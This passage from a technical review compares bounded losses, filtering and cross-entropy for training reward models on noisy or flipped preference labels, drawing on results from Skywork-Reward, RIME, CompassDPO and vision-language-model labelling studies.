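| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 66.5% | 55.3% | 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 60.6% | 64.0% | 69.4% |

The collaborative method beat cross-entropy in every row, but the added label flips do not explain all of the gain. Its RewardBench accuracy was 11.1 points higher than cross-entropy's after training on HH-RLHF without added flips, and 9.9 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped. HH-RLHF probably contains many wrong labels to begin with, but ordering the training data from easy to hard could also have contributed.

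The benefit carried over to policies. In a summarisation test using reward models trained without added label flips, GPT-4 preferred summaries from the collaborative method's policy to the reference summaries in 51% of cases and preferred the references in 12%. With an ordinary reward model, the figures were 31% and 27%.

With 40% of the labels flipped, ROPO's loss beat cross-entropy in two rows, but on HH-RLHF it was barely better than guessing. A loss that worked well for policies can therefore fail in a reward model, although the training settings may not have suited it.

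### When to filter

All these methods use margins to identify errors, and margins change during training, so the results depend on when the methods are applied. If they are applied too early, many correct pairs still have low margins because the model has not learned them. In the version of the length example with differences of five units, the hard pairs' margins fall to about −1.7 under cross-entropy before rising back above zero. A filter that permanently dropped the lowest tenth of pairs when those margins were lowest would remove exactly the ten hard pairs, leaving nothing in the training data to make the model unlearn the shortcut.

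Filtering too late causes the opposite problem. In the earlier four-pass example, a mislabelled pair had a margin of −4.0 after one pass and +0.9 after four. A filter would easily catch it after the first pass, but after the fourth it would look like a correctly labelled pair the model had learned.

Liang and colleagues saw signs of this second problem. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and correct pairs were already similar after the first pass and grew more similar after the second. Part of that change may come from the measurement, because they used the first pass's policy as the reference for the second, which resets the margins. But with flipped labels on TL;DR, DPO's win rate also generally fell after the first pass, while ROPO's rose by 8 to 24 points in the second.

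In CompassDPO, Liu and colleagues normally wait until 30% of training is over before they reverse any labels. When they started at the first step, Pythia could do worse than under ordinary DPO, whereas waiting for anything from 10% to 40% of training worked about equally well. They attribute the worse results to unstable early margins. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that sparsemax splits the budget equally when every margin is zero, so every pair gets w = 0.3 whether its label is right or wrong.

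Waiting also has a drawback, because CompassDPO trains on any wrong labels it sees before it begins reversing labels. When Liu and colleagues put all the flipped pairs into the waiting period, the results were worse than when the flips were spread throughout training, especially at higher flip rates. CompassDPO still did better than DPO.

A filter can avoid mistaking memorised labels for correct ones by scoring each pair with a model that has not trained on it. A filter that works batch by batch does this during the first pass, because it computes each margin before the pair's first update. It no longer does so on later passes, when both reviewers in collaborative reward modelling may have memorised the same label. Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by difficulty using validation losses, which avoid this problem but required six extra training runs. These losses also don't help with shortcuts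 that all the models share.

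## Comparisons of the losses in reward-model training

Few published studies train separate reward models on language data with cross-entropy and with a bounded loss. One that does is *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which is easy to miss because it lists the bounded loss as "tempered log". Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-27B with each of eight losses, for two passes over about 82,000 preference pairs. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

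| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Cross-entropy with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
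| Squared loss on the margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The first row is the usual loss on the margin, which the paper calls the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper uses "cross-entropy" for the last row, a different loss that pushes each chosen answer's score above zero and each rejected answer's score below zero without comparing the two.

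With p = σ(Δ), the tempered log loss is

(1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t negative.

Setting q = 1 − t turns this into generalized cross-entropy with q above 1, beyond the range Zhang and Sabuncu considered. The loss is therefore bounded. At t = −1, for example, its gradient weight is 0.125 at a tie, 0.0021 at a margin of −3 and 0.000006 at −6. Relative to its value at a tie, the weight falls much more sharply than under the tanh-based loss.

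Tempered log scored 0.9 points lower than cross-entropy. Almost all of the gap comes from a four-point loss on Chat Hard, a category of adversarial comparisons. A loss that gives little weight to hard but correct pairs could well do badly there, although the squared loss, which gives such pairs the most weight, also lost 2.4 points. The row with a temperature gives a rough idea of how much small training details matter. Dividing the margin by a constant only changes the units of the scores, yet the Chat result fell by 1.5 points.

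The result for tempered log may not carry over to milder bounded losses, because values of q above 1 have a defect that the tanh-based loss lacks. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A, but the model scores B more than 1.1 points above A. At q = 2, the minority's labels outweigh the majority's, and training widens B's lead. Under the tanh-based loss, the average update always favours A.

The training data also left little room for a bounded loss to help. About 73% of the labels came from the reward model ArmoRM, which scored five answers to each prompt, with the highest-scoring answer becoming the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Such labels can be biased, but they contain no accidental clicks. From a dataset of safety comparisons, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, because training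 on all the adversarial pairs had hurt the model's general judgement more than it improved safety. This filter removed pairs that the model ranked wrongly, which the losses could have treated differently.

Changing the data affected the score more than changing the loss did. With ordinary cross-entropy, the same language model scored 88.1 after training on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs and 93.8 after training on the selected 82,000. The score rose to 94.3 after the team removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and training on a version filtered further to 66,000 pairs gave a score of 96.3.

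The successor project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), also credits its gains to data. People and language models together curated 26 million pairs from a set of 40 million, and the best resulting model, which has 8 billion parameters, ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) likewise keeps cross-entropy for its reward models and handles noisy preferences by weighting the training data.

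### Simulated robots with flipped labels

Bounded losses did better than cross-entropy in a test with many wrong labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from comparisons between short clips of simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels and reversed 30% of them at random. The baseline algorithm, PEBBLE, uses cross-entropy. The table gives the robot's total true reward for the first two tasks and its success rate in percent for the last two, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

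| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PEBBLE) | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14 | 9 ± 5 |
| Label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28 ± 21 | 4 ± 2 |
| Mean absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71 ± 31 | 18 ± 27 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36 ± 35 | 20 ± 31 |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74 ± 21 | 38 ± 26 |
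| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80 ± 28 | 59 ± 42 |

Mean absolute error is another name for the tanh-based loss here, and truncated cross-entropy is also bounded. The logarithm in cross-entropy can be written as an endless sum,

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …,

and this loss keeps the first four terms. One term would give the tanh-based loss, and all of them give cross-entropy. With four terms, the loss never exceeds 2.08, and its weight is 0.47 at a tie, 0.17 at −3 and 0.01 at −6.

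Both bounded losses beat cross-entropy on all four tasks. The gains were clearest for mean absolute error on Quadruped and Button Press. On Walker, mean absolute error's advantage of 22 was tiny compared with a standard deviation of 295. Label smoothing, which hardly lowers the weight of confidently wrong pairs, did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy on three tasks.

Filtering did better than either bounded loss on every task. The simpler filter had an advantage because it dropped up to 30% of the pairs, and 30% was the true flip rate. RIME's own filter keeps a pair if its cross-entropy loss is below a threshold that adapts during training, and reverses the label if the loss exceeds 6.9, which corresponds to a margin below −6.9. RIME then trains on the kept and reversed pairs with cross-entropy. The theory behind the threshold assumes that the model already gives every correctly labelled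 pair a low loss, which is false for hard pairs.

RIME also pre-trains the reward model on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and much of its advantage depends on this warm start. Without it, the filter scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, about the same as mean absolute error. The warm start without the filter scored 483 and 26%. Cheng and colleagues did not combine the warm start with a bounded loss, so they did not test whether mean absolute error would have gained as much from it.

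At a flip rate of 30%, doubling the number of labelled comparisons raised RIME's result from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 39% to 80% on Button Press.

### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can judge a robot's progress in place of a person. Two projects that used these judgments as labels reached different conclusions about mean absolute error.

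In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate single images or clips, for instance as bad, average or good. Of their changes, replacing cross-entropy with mean absolute error gave what they call the "most significant improvement" on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. They attribute this to the loss's proven robustness to wrong labels, which Gemini can produce by hallucinating. Label smoothing did not help in the one task where they tried it, perhaps because it requires guessing what fraction of the labels are wrong.

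However, these are ratings of single items, so the loss does not act on a margin between two answers. The printed formula for the rating probabilities also makes the explanation doubtful. It first rescales the scores within each batch to between 0 and 1. With three equally wide rating classes, every predicted probability then stays between about 0.22 and 0.43. The model therefore cannot be confidently wrong about any rating, and the factor 1/p that distinguishes cross-entropy from mean absolute error varies only about twofold. If the training code used the formula as printed, the gain must have come largely from something other than ignoring extreme errors.

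Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained on pairs of images, asking a smaller model, Ovis2, which image showed a robot arm closer to its goal. Cross-entropy and mean absolute error performed about equally well over five runs on each of four tasks, so Müller and Kudenko kept cross-entropy.

Müller and Kudenko offer two explanations. The first is that Ovis2's errors were not random, since it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on every task. The second is that their method uses only the order of the scores, so it is unaffected if contradictory labels shrink the gaps between scores under cross-entropy. The first explanation is weaker than it seems because they sampled the images in random order. A preference for the second image then acts like uniform label flips, which symmetric losses tolerate.

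Label quality explains more. Ovis2 was right in 59.4% of comparisons for pressing a button, 54.7% for opening a window, 48.5% for opening a door and 47.7% for opening a drawer. Always choosing the same position would score 49.5%, because the test included each image paired with itself. The labels for the door and drawer tasks therefore carried almost no information for either loss to use. If the errors in the other two tasks were labels flipped at a uniform rate, matching the results of clean labels would take about 25 times as many comparisons for the button and about 90 times as many for the window.

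The reward model's quality is also hard to see because it was used for potential-based reward shaping, in which the robot receives the environment's true reward plus the change in a learned estimate of its progress. This addition can speed up or slow down learning but cannot change which behaviour is best. In a separate test with artificial labels, even runs with every label reversed eventually did better than training without any shaping. A setup in which such bad reward models can still help is unlikely to reveal a modest difference between losses.

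### How Adam changes the comparison

The escape-time calculations assumed plain gradient descent. Most of these reward models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient. Doubling a loss doubles both the average gradient and this square root, so the update stays the same. If every margin is zero, Adam therefore cancels the twofold difference between the weights that cross-entropy and the tanh-based loss give each pair.

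Adam can cancel far larger differences if all pairs have small weights at the same time. The earlier example had a reward model that scores answers only by length, with 90 easy pairs at a margin of +6 and ten hard pairs at −6. With a learning rate of 0.01 and steady gradients, Adam moves each coefficient by roughly 0.01 per step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Under cross-entropy, the length coefficient falls, the correctness coefficient rises, and the hard pairs reach a margin of zero after 300 steps. Under the tanh-based loss, both coefficients rise at first, and the hard pairs stay at a margin of −6. By about step 110, the easy pairs' margins have reached 8.2 and their weights are so small that the hard pairs outweigh them. The length coefficient then starts to fall, and the hard pairs reach zero after about 410 steps, a far smaller delay than with plain gradient descent. Real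 Adam would take longer than 410 steps, because its running averages would still include the larger gradients from earlier in training.

Adam can compensate for the tanh-based loss's small gradients on confidently misranked pairs only if no other pairs have large gradients. A real dataset nearly always contains near-ties, which do. Suppose a batch has 98 tied pairs and two with a margin of −6. The two misranked pairs have 3.9% of the total gradient weight under cross-entropy and 0.02% under the tanh-based loss. Adam rescales the combined gradient of the batch, so it cannot restore the two pairs' share.

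### Training length and the range of scores

A short training run may produce few margins large enough for the losses to behave differently. Liu, Zeng and colleagues added a randomly initialised scoring layer to their language model and trained it for about 1,280 updates. Nishimori and colleagues trained their reward model for 100 passes over its data in their digit experiment, where bounded losses had their largest advantage.

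Language reward models can reach extreme margins as well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues) trained one from Llama-3.1-8B with cross-entropy for eight passes over HelpSteer2. On the RewardBench pairs it ranked wrongly, the rejected answer led by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. The tanh-based loss would give a training pair at −3.8 8% of the weight it gives a tie, and a pair at −20 practically none. These were test pairs, so margins on the training pairs may have been smaller.

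The design of the network can also limit the margins. Luu and colleagues ended their reward model with a tanh layer, which keeps each score between −1 and 1. They took this design from an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which Müller and Kudenko also built on. If Müller and Kudenko kept the tanh layer, the margin between two images could never fall below −2, where the tanh-based loss still gives a pair 42% of the weight it gives a tie. Mean absolute error would then never reduce a pair's weight to nearly zero.

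### Artificial flips and real mistakes

Luo and colleagues measured how well the margins of DPO policies identify pairs known to have flipped labels. Their method flagged 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correctly labelled ones, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were flipped. Flipped pairs were easier to identify from simulated margins than from those of a language model. A bounded loss also depends on the margins, so it would probably miss many of the flipped pairs too.

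The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained reward models on graded preferences such as "slightly better", using a loss whose boundaries between grades are learned during training. When every label was shifted by one grade, average RewardBench accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The learned boundaries can adjust to a consistent shift, but they cannot recover a preference from random grades.

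Cheng and colleagues ran a small test with five students who had no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a one-legged robot being trained to do backflips. They gave only 100 labels, and nearly 40% of these disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME learned consecutive backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The test did not include mean absolute error, so it does not show how a bounded loss handles such mistakes. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that resemble human ones more closely.

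### Accuracy and score gaps

Most comparisons of language reward models report how often the model ranks a pair correctly. This measure counts an error of 0.1 points the same as an error of 20. In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, training with their graded-preference loss led to 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the 433 with cross-entropy. The average size of an error fell much further, from 3.8 points with cross-entropy to 0.5 with the graded-preference loss, which produced no error larger than 2.5 points.

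Part of the fall in error size comes from smaller scores. The graded loss includes a penalty that discourages large scores, and halving every score would halve every error without improving the model. A fairer comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between answers' scores under the same model.

Accuracy can also fail to show damage from wrong labels. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about the same as the gap between cross-entropy and tempered log in *Skywork-Reward*. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contained no preference, but the model's scores still ordered answers by length. A policy trained on those scores would learn to change its answers' length.

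Accuracy can miss both a benefit and a drawback of bounded losses because it does not measure the size of score gaps. Bounded losses can preserve gaps that wrong labels would have shrunk, but the tanh-based loss can exaggerate the gap between two nearly equal answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues similarly cautioned that their highest RewardBench scores might reflect overfitting rather than a better reward for training policies.

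Training a policy on each reward model tests the gaps between rewards as well as their ranking. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) does this and reports win rates over the starting model for dialogue and summarisation at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40%. It compares its own method with cross-entropy, label smoothing and the unbiased correction. All three baselines are unbounded, so the comparison does not show how a reward model trained with a tanh-based loss would have done.
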